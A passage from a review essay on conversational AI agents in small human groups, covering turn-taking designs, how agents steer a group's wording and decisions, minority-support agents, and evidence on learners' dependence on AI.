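| Roundtable | At the table with the pair | Raise a hand with a ping, or speak after three seconds of silence | Asked Lisa to wait, then invited it to speak |
| Peripheral | Smaller, at the edge of the screen | Raise a hand silently until someone pressed a button to invite it in | Invited Lisa early and left it at the table |
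| Breakout | In a private room for each person | Talk only to the person who entered | Agreed on what to ask, then reported back |

At the roundtable, people had no button, so they had to manage Lisa by talking. One told it to "hold your horses". They felt free to ignore Lisa's raised hand while they finished a thought, but they rarely ignored it altogether. Even pairs too absorbed in discussion to leave Lisa an opening gave it a turn when the conversation slowed. Participants explained that they were following the same manners they would with a coworker. They knew Lisa would not mind an interruption, but their partner was watching, and one admitted to being "afraid of the judgment of other humans".

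In the peripheral arrangement, pairs had a button to bring Lisa in and send it out again, but they rarely sent it out. Many invited Lisa earlier than they had planned because they saw its raised hand and were curious. The software raised the hand if Lisa had not spoken for more than two minutes, whether or not it had a relevant point.

Once Lisa was at the table, most pairs left it there for the rest of the discussion, even when they were visibly frustrated. Sending it out could start a second discussion about whether it should go, as when one person asked their partner, "Why'd you kick her out?" People often gave way to avoid friction, so most peripheral discussions came to resemble the roundtable. Johnson and colleagues conclude that pairs restrained Lisa less with the button than when they had to rely on conversation.

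The breakout rooms kept Lisa out of the shared discussion. Pairs planned together, sometimes split the questions, and brought back only what they found useful. But Lisa could not hear the main discussion, and participants rated that discussion less fluent than in the other two arrangements. Some also used their private rooms against each other. One asked Lisa for an argument that would "destroy" their partner's reasoning, while the partner was asking Lisa how to be more persuasive.

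None of this shows that a particular arrangement reduces dominance, because Johnson and colleagues compared patterns of communication rather than the agent's share of the words. In their study, Lisa supplied many of the new ideas at the roundtable and in the breakout rooms, and people built on them. In the peripheral arrangement, people often produced ideas before inviting Lisa, which then mostly reworked those ideas. This suggests that a few minutes without the agent could protect a group's own ideas, but the only reliable difference in overall patterns was between the roundtable and the breakout rooms.

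The missed help was also hard to detect. Participants did not find Lisa significantly less useful in any arrangement, and more of them preferred the peripheral one overall than either alternative. Some liked being able to send Lisa away even though they had barely done so, so a control can make people more comfortable even if it doesn't make the agent talk less.

The raised hand led to different results with Jarvis partly because permission covered only one contribution. Lisa's invitation had no end, so someone had to withdraw it, which was awkward. A peer agent could return to the edge after each message, so that it would be silent by default and nobody would have to dismiss it. Johnson and colleagues suggest a similar agent that becomes less prominent by itself when people stop engaging with it.

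### Private prompts for one member

An agent can also help a quiet member without saying anything to the group. *ChatMuse* (Zhou, Alghofaili and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows a face-to-face conversation and displays suggestions in one person's headset, where the others can't see them. The suggestions cover what to say and how to behave. If Stuart wore the headset, the system might suggest that he explain how he would use the lighter, and Kevin would hear only what Stuart decided to say.

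The idea came from a preliminary study with ten people in three groups, reported in *Exploring Needs and Design Opportunities for Proactive Information Support* (Zhou, Rivera Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). One member of each group wore the headset, and a researcher wrote the suggestions by hand. In one group, a partner felt that the wearer, who was "generally a bit silent", seemed more engaged, but also sometimes said something irrelevant while the others were chatting casually.

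Wearers also had mixed feelings about the suggestions, which took no time from the group but could still take up a good deal of the wearer's attention. One felt pressure to respond even though they knew the suggestions were optional, and another felt obliged to look at the text even while saying something else. A third said constant suggestions created pressure and recommended showing them only when the conversation was flagging.

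Zhou and colleagues then tested the automatic version with 18 people in six groups. Most found both the suggestions and their timing helpful, but some received suggestions they did not need or got none when they wanted one. An agent that prompts members privately adds nothing to the shared discussion, but this does not necessarily give quiet members a fairer share of the talk. The evidence that it does is little more than one partner's impression.

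When the agent makes suggestions privately to one learner, the others also lose it as a peer, because they can't question or disagree with a member they can't hear. If Stuart reads out one of the agent's suggestions, Kevin can't tell that he is arguing with a language model. The rest of the group also can't judge how much the agent is contributing, which was easy when it talked too much.

### Who should hold the controls?

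The right amount of talk differs between groups. Johnson and colleagues describe Koala, an earlier agent by Houde and colleagues that joined brainstorming sessions in group chats. Participants found it helpful but disliked it when it dominated, and how active they wanted it to be depended on the person, the group and the task. The pairs who tried Inner Thoughts in Slack were also divided, and four of the 12 people chose the chattiest setting. So a fixed timer or threshold will be wrong for some groups.

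Letting the group decide solves this problem only if its members are willing to act. Johnson and colleagues' pairs had to agree as equals, which caused much of the friction. The Jarvis sessions avoided this because the researcher who led them gave the agent permission to speak. That arrangement worked smoothly, but we cannot tell from it whether students would manage an agent's raised hand equally well among themselves.

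In a class, the teacher could set limits before the discussion starts, so that nobody has to seem rude by enforcing them. This fits the advice of Jin and colleagues, who recommend that practitioners cap consecutive turns, use natural timing and choose a persona that matches the learning goal. One student could also chair the discussion and decide when the agent speaks, with a different student taking over in the next session. The chair could pass over the agent without seeming rude, because that would be part of the job. But the chair may be the member who most needs to hear an objection. If Kevin had the button, he could keep Bob quiet for as long as the compass stayed at the top of the list.

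## Does the agent steer the group's reasoning?

An agent can change the direction of a discussion without talking much. Suppose Bob writes one early message in the survival exercise, asking how the group will make a fire. Kevin and Stuart may spend the next five minutes on fire and never discuss the canvas. Bob has then steered them, because steering is any shift in a group's wording, reasoning or decision that the agent causes, whether or not anyone intended it.

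Experiments show fairly consistently that agents change the words people use. The evidence that agents change people's decisions is more mixed, and the effect seems to depend largely on the task and on how firmly people had already made up their minds.

### Words, framing, decisions and beliefs

| What changes | In the survival chat | How researchers can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Kevin says "fire kit" because Bob did | Compare groups whose agents used different terms |
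| Framing | The group asks how to stay warm instead of how to walk out | Compare which questions and concepts members connect |
| Decision | The compass drops from first place to eleventh | Compare final rankings with and without the agent |
| Private belief | Stuart still ranks the compass low when nobody is watching | Ask each member alone |

These changes do not always occur together. In the car dilemma that Jin and colleagues studied, agents affected how students supported their claims, but students' final choices mostly followed their first ones. Stuart might also accept a ranking to finish the exercise while still thinking it is wrong, and researchers would have to ask him alone to find out. The private rankings that Yan and colleagues collected after the chat suggest that their contrarian agent changed people's own opinions as well as what they were willing to say in front of the others.

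### Swaying a group without a good argument

The easiest way to influence a group is to speak early. If Bob posts a full ranking before the others have thought about the items, they will probably discuss Bob's list instead of making their own. Johnson and colleagues tentatively suggest that people benefit from taking a position before the agent joins in. Their voice agent, Lisa, tended to affirm what people said, which made the dominant opinion seem stronger than it was. People without a firm view then had to follow the agent's remarks while trying not to feel outnumbered.

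An agent can also hold its position by repeating "canvas first" indefinitely, whereas people often give in because they are tired of arguing or want to be agreeable.

Summaries can steer the group too, although they look more neutral. If Bob writes, "So far we have lighter, canvas, compass", this keeps Kevin's compass under discussion and leaves out the steel wool that Stuart mentioned once. The next few messages will probably be about the three listed items.

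Finally, the others may ask the agent to settle a doubt. If Kevin and Stuart disagree about the lighter and one of them asks Bob, the answer may end the argument even without a good reason. The answer's wording also matters. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that messages to individuals were most persuasive when detailed and moderately confident. Very confident messages shifted people's ratings but did not make them significantly more likely to switch sides. Language models can produce detail about almost anything, so detail is a poor sign that an answer is right. People with stronger initial beliefs also reported being influenced less, which suggests that Bob's answer would affect a hesitant Stuart more than a confident Kevin.

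### Forty rounds of describing one shape

The most detailed evidence on how agents influence a group's language comes from a game in which players exchanged no arguments. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, recruited 127 people from universities in China. Each session had 24 players, some of them agents running on the model Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Everyone saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired the players at random, and each player described the figure in one English sentence. They then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. Players earned more money when their sentences were more similar. They knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many agents there were.

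Chen and colleagues ran the game with five proportions of agents. Consensus in the table is the average similarity of the players' final descriptions.

| Agents' share of players | People | Agents | Final consensus | Conceptual-lexical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 | None |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 | Below 1 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 | 1.24 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 | 1.27 |

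Consensus was slightly stronger with a few agents than with none, but much weaker with eight or twelve. It was strong again with 18 agents, but the players settled on different kinds of words. In the session with three agents, they settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while in the session with 18 they settled on "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". A language model rated how far the final descriptions compared the figure to something in the real world, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18.

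Chen and colleagues attribute this influence to two properties of the agents. The agents described the figure in similar ways from the start, because they all ran on the same model, and they changed their descriptions less than people did. People borrowed more from their partners in the first 20 rounds. Once at least a third of the players were agents, people moved further towards the agents' initial descriptions than the agents moved towards people's.

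A further session supports this explanation. When Chen and colleagues replaced the eight agents' model with a smaller one that was less consistent from round to round, consensus rose from 0.53 to 0.73. Apparently, people converged more easily among themselves because the agents gave them a less stable position to move towards.

People in the game session with 18 agents agreed less with the final description than people in the session with three agents, although both groups had converged about equally. At lower proportions of agents, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, but this reluctance disappeared with 18 agents. That session had only six people, but their answers suggest that a group can settle on a description that its human members do not particularly like.

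### Words are easier to change than ideas

Chen and colleagues put the agents' contribution to the final vocabulary at 60.7% when agents made up a third of the players. This figure compares the average agent with the average person and is not the share of words that agents supplied. A result of 50% would mean that the two contributed equally. The researchers took the words that appeared in every one of the last five rounds and counted who had used each word in the first three rounds after it appeared. They divided the agents' uses by the agents' share of the players, did the same for people, and calculated the agents' percentage of the two results combined.

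A score of 60.7% therefore means that each agent used these words about one and a half times as often as each person. Since there were twice as many people as agents, the agents would account for roughly 44% of the early uses, which is more than their one-third share of the group but less than a majority.

Chen and colleagues scored ideas in the same way, after grouping descriptions with similar meanings. For example, "a rabbit sitting down" and "a resting bunny" would probably belong to the same group. The conceptual-lexical ratio compares the two scores:

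ratio = (conceptual score + 0.01) / (lexical score + 0.01)

The added 0.01 prevents division by zero. A ratio above 1 means the agents influenced the ideas more than the words. With eight agents, the ratio was 0.599, which implies a conceptual score of about 36%. The agents therefore contributed more than their share of the words but less than their share of the ideas. With 18 agents, the conceptual score was 100%.

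Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions for the eight agents. In one session, they told the agents to reuse or imitate their partners' wording. The ratio fell by 42.8%, to 0.342, and consensus did not change significantly. In another, they told the agents to keep their own wording. The ratio more than doubled, to 1.304, and consensus fell by 9.6%, so these agents gained influence over the ideas but made it harder for the group to agree.

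This suggests that designers can reduce steering with a simple instruction. But the ratio isn't a direct measure of conceptual influence, since it also falls if the agents' influence on the words increases. Consensus with eight agents was also already well below the human-only level, so the accommodating agents only avoided making a poor result significantly worse. Finally, each condition had just one session, and players in a session influence one another, so a single popular description early on could account for part of any difference between conditions.

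### Why a group of three is different

One agent in a group of three is also a third of the members, but the 60.7% does not apply to it. The eight agents in the game reinforced one another because they started with similar descriptions. Someone who met three of them in a row would see much the same wording each time and might reasonably take it for the group's usual expression. Bob is the only agent in his group, so if he calls the tangram an asymmetrical arrangement of triangles and both Kevin and Stuart call it a rabbit, nobody else supports his description.

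The players also could not ask each other anything. They saw one sentence from an anonymous partner, then moved on to someone else. In a group chat, Kevin can ask Bob for a reason, and Stuart can read the answer and disagree with it. This gives them a defence, but only if they use it.

Copying was also a sensible strategy in the game, because players earned money for matching and there was no correct description. Students ranking survival items, by contrast, have a reason to resist a bad suggestion. If English was their second language, the players may also have borrowed phrases more readily than most people. The game shows how influence can spread without persuasion, but measuring how strongly one agent affects its teammates would require an experiment with groups of three.

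### How a facilitator can shift a budget

Google DeepMind's two studies used groups of three, but their agents were facilitators rather than peers. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people to help divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, every member of a group privately split a budget among three charities, discussed the split with the others for five minutes, and then privately made a final split. Groups that agreed more closely had more say over where the real money went.

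The first study, with 204 people, compared facilitators running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. The second, with 675 people, compared no facilitator with two versions of a Gemini facilitator. One version mainly summarised the discussion, while the other worked from a list of common problems, such as agreeing too soon or giving no reasons, and usually responded with questions or prompts.

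Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement in either study. The median agreement after the first discussion was already 91 out of 100, which left little room for an increase. But some allocations changed. The Global Fund for Women's share of the budget was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-focused facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one.

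Parisi and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that facilitators often repeated unusual proposals, which made the proposals seem more legitimate and gave the group a number to start from. If Kevin suggests giving a charity only 5% and the facilitator writes, "One proposal is 5%", Stuart may begin negotiating from 5% instead of 30%. This effect, which psychologists call anchoring, is a plausible explanation, but Parisi and colleagues did not test it, for example by preventing a facilitator from repeating numbers. The larger shift also came from the facilitator that mostly asked questions, which would be surprising if summaries were the main cause. The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, so another study should check whether the same charity loses money again.

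Participants' own accounts would not have revealed the problem. Most preferred having a facilitator, and many said that it made the discussion more inclusive. Yet in the second study, the average rating for feeling heard was nearly the same with a facilitator (4.4 out of 5) as without one (4.5), and the balance of turns did not improve. Parisi and colleagues had to compare many groups with and without a facilitator to discover that a charity was losing money, which a single group could not have detected.

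An agent can also help a group by influencing its process. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hiring task in which each member knew different facts about three candidates. The group could identify the best candidate only by combining these facts. A GPT-5 facilitator summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and raised objections when a group agreed quickly. It had no access to the candidates' ratings and did not know who was best.

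All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with a facilitator, compared with 32.6% of groups without one. The result was the same whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. When the facilitator wrote to the whole group, members also revealed more of the facts about the best candidate that only they knew, an average of 2.3 instead of 1.7.

Some of the improvement may come from greater agreement rather than better judgement. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Even so, the facilitator had more to bring out in the hiring task than in the charity studies. In the hiring task, people had useful facts they were not sharing, so getting them to talk could improve the decision. In the charity task, everyone had the same information and mostly agreed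 already.

### Words that remain when the agent is gone

An agent's wording can still influence people after the conversation ends. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports an experiment in which 97 people answered five customer complaints using ChatGPT, which had been instructed to be either warm and empathetic or formal. An interviewer then asked them face to face how a team should handle complaints, without knowing which version each person had used.

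People repeat some words because they are talking about the same task, so Riedl and colleagues compared each remark with the words that the person's own ChatGPT had used and with the words that someone in the other condition had seen. On average, a remark shared 3.00 words with the person's own version and 2.79 with the other. The difference was statistically significant but small, about one extra word in every five remarks.

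In a second experiment, 20 teams of three or four people worked on a puzzle for 40 minutes with a voice assistant. The assistant played recorded messages at fixed times and was not a language model. Riedl and colleagues checked whether teams adopted the assistant's words, for example by switching from "diamonds" to "gems". After a message, the teams' use of the assistant's terms for the main parts of the puzzle rose by about 6 percentage points more than their use of terms it had not mentioned. The increase was 15 points when the assistant was helpful and had a human voice.

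Saying "gems" instead of "diamonds" does no harm, and a shared term can make teamwork easier. A name matters more when it contains a judgement. If Bob calls the compass "the navigation item", Kevin's plan to walk out sounds reasonable, but "the thing we can't use without a starting point" already contains an objection to that plan. Neither of Riedl and colleagues' experiments tested whether such loaded terms change what a group decides.

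### When several agents agree

A group with more than one agent can put a learner in the minority. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 94 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents, which they knew were AI. The agents agreed with each person on one topic and disagreed on the other. Everyone saw the same arguments in the same order, so the main difference was how many agents appeared to hold the view.

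People who faced three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who faced one such agent moved 0.16 points away from it. When the agents agreed with people, their views became more extreme with five agents (by 0.58 points) than with three (by 0.13). The result for one agent (0.25) did not differ reliably from either, so the effect did not simply grow with the number of agents.

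Song and colleagues distinguish between informational influence, where people go along with others because they treat their views as evidence, and normative influence, where they do so to fit in. When three human classmates agree, it often makes sense to treat their agreement as evidence because they may have reached the answer separately. Three agents running on the same script or model give a learner little more evidence than a single agent would.

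People seemed to feel more pressure to fit in as the number of agents grew. NUS Computing's *When AI Talks in Groups* (2025), the university's account of the study, reports that 3% of people felt pressure to agree with one agent, 12% with three and 20% with five. Each condition had about 30 people, so these percentages represent roughly one, four and six people. The account also reports that five disagreeing agents were less persuasive than three because people resisted being ganged up on. This is possible, but Song and colleagues report a reliable difference for disagreeing agents only between one and three.

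Each person in the study was alone with the agents, a setup closer to SAGE, which placed one student with three AI classmates, than to Kevin, Stuart and Bob. Learners might find it much easier to resist the agents if another person shared their doubt, but the study didn't test this. The agents may also conform to one another. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that language models conformed to a majority 13.3% of the time when its members had no stated identity and 17.4% when they were other AI systems. A second agent added to provide another view may therefore repeat the first one's.

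### Steering on purpose to protect a minority

Groups often silence their own members, even without AI. In a group of four, three people who agree may never hear the fourth person's objection, especially if they have power over that person. Designers can use an agent's influence to make it easier for members to disagree.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested a GPT-4o agent that played devil's advocate. The 48 participants, all in Korea, were split into 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus, and the background information encouraged the junior to prefer a different option from the seniors. The groups discussed a promotion and a choice of business partner, once with the agent and once without. After about every eight messages, the agent acknowledged the majority's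 view and then gently questioned it.

People were more satisfied with the agent present. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55, and with the decision from 5.31 to 5.89. Juniors' satisfaction with the decision rose from 4.08 to 4.96. Psychological safety did not change significantly, and juniors still felt far less safe (4.08) than seniors (6.17). The agent may have made disagreement seem more normal, but it did not change who controlled the bonus. The study did not measure whether the decisions were better.

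A more ambitious design lets the junior disagree in secret by sending a private message to the agent, which rewrites it and posts it as its own opinion. The agent also raises objections of its own, so the seniors can't tell which ones came from the junior. When Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) first described this system in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, they expected it to make juniors feel safer.

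*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared the ordinary devil's advocate with a version that let juniors send private messages, in 24 groups. Juniors participated more when they could send private messages, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. Groups with the ordinary devil's advocate again had a better atmosphere and were more satisfied. This probably doesn't independently confirm the earlier result, because the experiment used the same roles, tasks and timing as the study of 12 groups and probably includes its data.

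*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that this failed because the seniors gave little weight to messages they thought an AI had written. When the group dismissed a junior's opinion for this reason, the junior could not defend it or say whose it was. Keeping the source secret protected the junior from blame but also prevented them from getting credit for the idea.

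This is a good reason not to have the agent speak for a quiet student in a learning group. If Bob posts Stuart's point about the spark and Kevin ignores it, Stuart may conclude that the idea was bad. Bob could instead ask a question that gives Stuart an opening, such as whether an empty lighter is good for anything. Stuart could then make the point himself and get the credit for it. He might still say nothing, but the agent would not have taken his idea.

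### When does steering wrong a learner?

Teachers steer their students all the time. A teacher who asks what happens when you flick an empty lighter knows where the question leads, but this doesn't wrong the students, because they have to work out the answer themselves and can check it. The same question is just as acceptable when Bob asks it.

Steering is wrong when it bypasses the learner's judgement. If Bob repeats "canvas first" until Kevin gives up, Kevin may have a better ranking but no better reason for it. If Bob writes that everyone agrees on the compass when Stuart has said nothing, he misrepresents Stuart to the group. When three agents repeat one model's opinion, it appears to have more support than it does. One test is whether the influence would still work if the learner understood it. Kevin can know why Bob asked about the lighter and still learn from the question. But if he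 knew that three apparently independent opinions came from the same script, he would have little reason to count them separately.

Neither a correct result nor a lack of bad intentions makes it acceptable to steer a group that is there to learn how to reach such results. Nobody at Google DeepMind wanted the facilitators to take money from a particular charity, but a designer who releases a similar system is responsible for checking whether it has a similar effect. The designer can check by comparing the decisions of many groups with and without the agent, including on questions where the designer has no preferred answer.

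On moral questions, even honest arguments can be a problem when the same agent is in every group. In an ordinary discussion, a student who argues that the car should swerve may persuade two classmates. If one model makes the same case in ten groups of two students each, it pushes 20 students in the same direction, and their agreement will look like independent judgement when the class comes together. A teacher could reduce this risk by giving the agents in different groups different positions to defend.

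## Do learners come to depend on the agent?

An agent that steers a discussion fairly can still leave learners unable to manage without it. Suppose Kevin and Stuart do well in the survival exercise with Bob, and a week later their teacher gives them a new problem about a crash in a desert, with no agent in the chat. If they do worse than classmates who never had an agent, they have probably come to depend on Bob. Doing worse than they did with Bob wouldn't be enough to show that the help did harm, because almost anyone does worse after losing a capable teammate.

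Researchers rarely run this test with groups. They more often look at whether learners check the AI's work less, explain less to each other, or contribute little to the result. These are weaker signs of dependence, and each is ambiguous. Kevin may skip checking a suggestion because Stuart has already checked it, and Stuart may use Bob's words because he agrees with them.

Four studies cover most of these signs. In *When ChatGPT joins the team*, Agostini, Serbati and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT away from groups and tested the members individually. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026) recorded how students talked and how much AI-written code they used. In *Less Deliberate in Teams*, Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) asked students how they checked AI output alone and in teams. In *Defensible but Not Owned*, Yu, Tu and colleagues estimated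 how much of a finished text was the student's own, but only for students working alone.

| Study | Learners | Work without the AI | Checking | Explanation between people | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agostini and colleagues | Groups of four to six | Individual tests, group products | – | Groups' written accounts | – |
| Daryanto and colleagues | One student or a pair | – | Students' sense of responsibility | Number and type of remarks | Share of AI-written code |
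| Nizamani and colleagues | Students alone and in teams | – | Students' own reports | – | – |
| Yu and colleagues | One student | – | – | – | Score based on copying and revision |

### Taking the agent away from the group

The study by Agostini and colleagues comes closest to the desert test. It involved 102 trainee special-education teachers, aged 39 on average, who worked in 21 groups during a single four-hour session. The groups first chose a digital technology to support a learning goal, then designed a lesson around it. Eight groups had ChatGPT 3.5 for the first task only, and 13 had it for the second task only. The groups were told to treat ChatGPT as a group member, ask for its view and challenge its proposals. Each trainee took a 13-question test alone at the start and after each task.

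Scores rose after the task with ChatGPT and did not fall after the task without it. Groups that no longer had ChatGPT produced lessons as good as those of the groups using it (14.75 out of 18, compared with 14.38). Agostini and colleagues conclude that these results do not fit a "dependency" interpretation.

The results are evidence against a large, immediate loss, but the study could easily have missed a smaller one. The test's internal consistency was only 0.28 to 0.39, when it would be close to 1 if the questions reliably measured the same knowledge. Gains in total score did not differ reliably between the periods with and without ChatGPT, and only the questions about technology showed a reliable advantage for ChatGPT. For the group products of the eight groups that lost ChatGPT, the 95% confidence interval for the average change ran from a drop of 2.4 points to a rise of 7.4. Every group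 had ChatGPT in at least one task, so there was no comparison group that had never had the agent. Learners also spent less than two hours with the chatbot, which is little time to form a habit.

The groups' own accounts are less reassuring. Although the instructions described ChatGPT as a colleague, 43% of groups reported consulting it as an expert on which technology to choose, and only 10% described it as a peer in that choice. One group wrote that with ChatGPT "there was less discussion and we all immediately agreed" to its proposal. In the opinion piece *Is AI quietly eroding the social core of student teamwork?*, Akinmolayan Taiwo also worries about AI replacing discussion, because a student can ask an AI to clarify a teammate's idea and the teammate never has to explain it.

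### One learner with AI, or two

Daryanto and colleagues tested whether a human partner changes how students use AI. They recruited ten pairs of computer science students who already knew their partners. Each student spent 17 minutes on programming problems in each of three arrangements: alone with an AI, with their partner and one shared AI, and with their partner and a personal AI each. The order varied between pairs.

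The AI, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, could speak up after five seconds in which nobody talked or typed, but at most once every 20 seconds. It had instructions to give hints without revealing full solutions too early. If a student wrote a comment asking for code, the AI wrote a to-do list instead, but the student could then reveal the code for each step.

| Measure | One student with AI | Pair with shared AI | Pair with personal AIs |
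|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of remarks | 35.9 | 144.3 | 133.6 |
| Remarks asking for information or help | 35.1% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| Remarks giving reasons for a proposal | 0% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Remarks acknowledging or agreeing | 6.7% | 16.4% | 14.5% |
| Remarks disagreeing | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| AI-written code in the solution | 23.1% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| AI suggestions used, discussed or followed up | 83.1% | 67.2% | 45.0% |
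| Sub-tasks completed, out of three | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Talk increased fourfold, but the increase per student was probably smaller. If the averages combine the remarks of both members of a pair, each student made about 72 remarks with a shared AI and 67 with personal ones, roughly twice as many as a student working alone.

The percentages can also be misleading. Multiplying them by the averages gives about 13 requests for information from a student alone, 17 from a pair with a shared AI and 19 from a pair with personal AIs. Pairs made more requests in total, but they also did much more of everything else, which lowered the percentage. They gave about eight reasons for their proposals with a shared AI and three or four with personal ones, while students alone gave none. A student with no partner has nobody to persuade, so some of this increase was inevitable. It still matters for learning,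 because having to give reasons is one of the main benefits of working in a group.

The difference in AI-written code was statistically reliable, but its size is very uncertain. For students working alone, the confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 66.5%. The low figures for pairs must be a statistical model's estimates rather than simple averages, because one pair took 56% of its code from the AI, which alone would bring the average for ten pairs to almost 6%.

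Performance did not differ reliably between the three arrangements, so two people with AI completed about as much as one person with AI. A software company would gain little from adding the second person, but in a class the conversation between the two may matter more than how much code they write.

Daryanto and colleagues did not test what students learned. Students rated collaborative learning at 4.63 when they worked alone with an AI. The rating was 0.93 points higher when they shared an AI with a partner and 0.55 points higher when each partner had their own AI, but a scale about collaboration naturally favours working with a partner. The study shows what adding a human partner does for students using AI, but it had no pairs without AI, so it cannot show how AI affects a pair.

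A randomised experiment with 71 university students in groups of three did include human-only groups. *Building Regulation Capacity in Human-AI Collaborative Learning* reports that groups with an agent running on GPT-4o mini performed no better than groups without one, but relied less on planning and adjusting their work together. *Human-AI Collaboration Reconfigures Group Regulation from Socially Shared to Hybrid Co-Regulation*, the main paper on the same experiment, describes a rise in directive talk. These findings concern control during the task rather than the ability to work alone later, but a group that leaves its planning to an agent gets less practice at planning.

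### How a human partner may curb reliance

Daryanto and colleagues think the partner acts as a witness to a student's use of the AI. One student felt "a little bit of pressure" not to look reliant on AI in front of another person. Students also rated how responsible they felt for understanding the AI's suggestions before using them. The average was 6.05 out of 7 when partners shared an AI and could both see every exchange, compared with 2.80 when students worked alone and 2.60 when partners had personal AIs.

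But these ratings do not explain the drop in AI-written code. Pairs with personal AIs felt no more responsible than students working alone, yet they used as little AI-written code as pairs with a shared AI. Partners in these pairs could see the code and ask each other about it, although they could not see each other's questions to the AI. A partner is also another source of help. Stuart has less need to ask Bob about the lighter if he can discuss it with Kevin, who may also spot a mistake that Stuart would miss.

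Working with a human partner does little to prevent reliance on the AI if the partner relies on it too. The two students who took 56% of their code from the AI hardly spoke to each other, and one said they were "habituated to use AI rather than talking to a human". Across all arrangements, students used more AI-written code and felt less responsible for understanding it as the 90-minute session went on. They may have been tired or have grown used to accepting the AI's help. Either way, a short study of a fresh group could underestimate reliance.

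*How GenAI Mentor Configurations Shape Early Collaborative Dynamics* (Zha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two eighth-grade classes in China, with 38 students in total, designing a "smart garden". In one class each group shared an AI mentor, and in the other each student had a personal one. The groups that shared a mentor stayed better aligned. Those with personal mentors explored more, but their discussions were more fragmented and the teacher had to step in more often. With only one class per arrangement, differences between the classes could explain the result. Still, it suggests that a shared agent is better suited to reaching a joint decision, while personal ones may help students develop separate ideas first.

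### Less AI in teams, but also less checking

A partner who shares the screen may notice careless use of AI, but students do much of their teamwork apart. Nizamani and colleagues followed 96 undergraduates on a US data analytics course through three individual homework assignments and three team project milestones. The students used language models as tools, not as team members, and reported their use after each assignment.

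Between 82% and 85% of students used AI on each homework assignment, compared with 39.6% on the first team milestone and 75.0% and 78.1% on the next two. The first milestone involved choosing a topic and finding data, with no coding, which partly explains the initial drop. Of the 95 students with enough data, 85 used AI in most of their individual work. Of those 85, 18 did not use it in most of their team's work (about one in five, or 18.9% of all 95). Three students did the reverse.

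Testing fell from 33.2% to 13.8% of all the methods that students ticked for checking AI-written code, a drop of 19.4 percentage points. Nizamani and colleagues describe this as a fall in the share of students who ran tests, but by their other count, that share averaged 54.6% on individual homework. The 19.4-point drop is also based on figures that include students who had not used AI and so had nothing to test. Among those who had used it, testing fell even more, from 59.5% to 20.5%, and the proportion who checked nothing rose from 3.7% to 8.1%.

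These results suggest that the same team can make one student less reliant on AI and another more careless with it. If students who rely on AI at home can manage without it in a team, their teammates may be giving them the help they would otherwise get from a model. But those who continue to use AI appear to check it less carefully, perhaps because everyone assumes that someone else will find the mistakes.

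Dividing up the work could produce both results without any change in attitude. If one member of a team of four writes the code with AI and tests it, the other three can truthfully report that they neither used AI nor ran tests. They would seem independent even though the team depended on AI as much as before. To rule this out, researchers would need each team's AI logs and a record of who tested what. Nizamani and colleagues suggest that teachers ask students for such evidence, such as attached test logs.

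### Indirect evidence from learners working alone

Studies of individual learners can show how dependence on an AI might develop, but they are only indirect evidence about groups, where other members may question the AI or work without it.

The largest study is a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a US public university in autumn 2025. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned instructors to courses with or without a GPT-4o tutor that drew on the course materials. Where they could compare sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation on the course website by 0.90. Across all courses, the estimated drop in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, but this estimate is less certain. Participation included activities such as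 discussion posts, assignments and quizzes, so students were missing more than pages the tutor could have summarised for them.

This result is worrying, but it does not show that students became dependent on the tutor. They had the tutor throughout the course, and their grades may have fallen because they skipped useful activities rather than because they could no longer work alone. About 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work.

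Experiments that remove the AI give mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved 12 problems with AI and then had to continue without it. They solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, solving fewer and skipping more than people who never had AI. Some of the gap may reflect differences in ability, since people who could not do fractions could pass the screening with the AI's answers.

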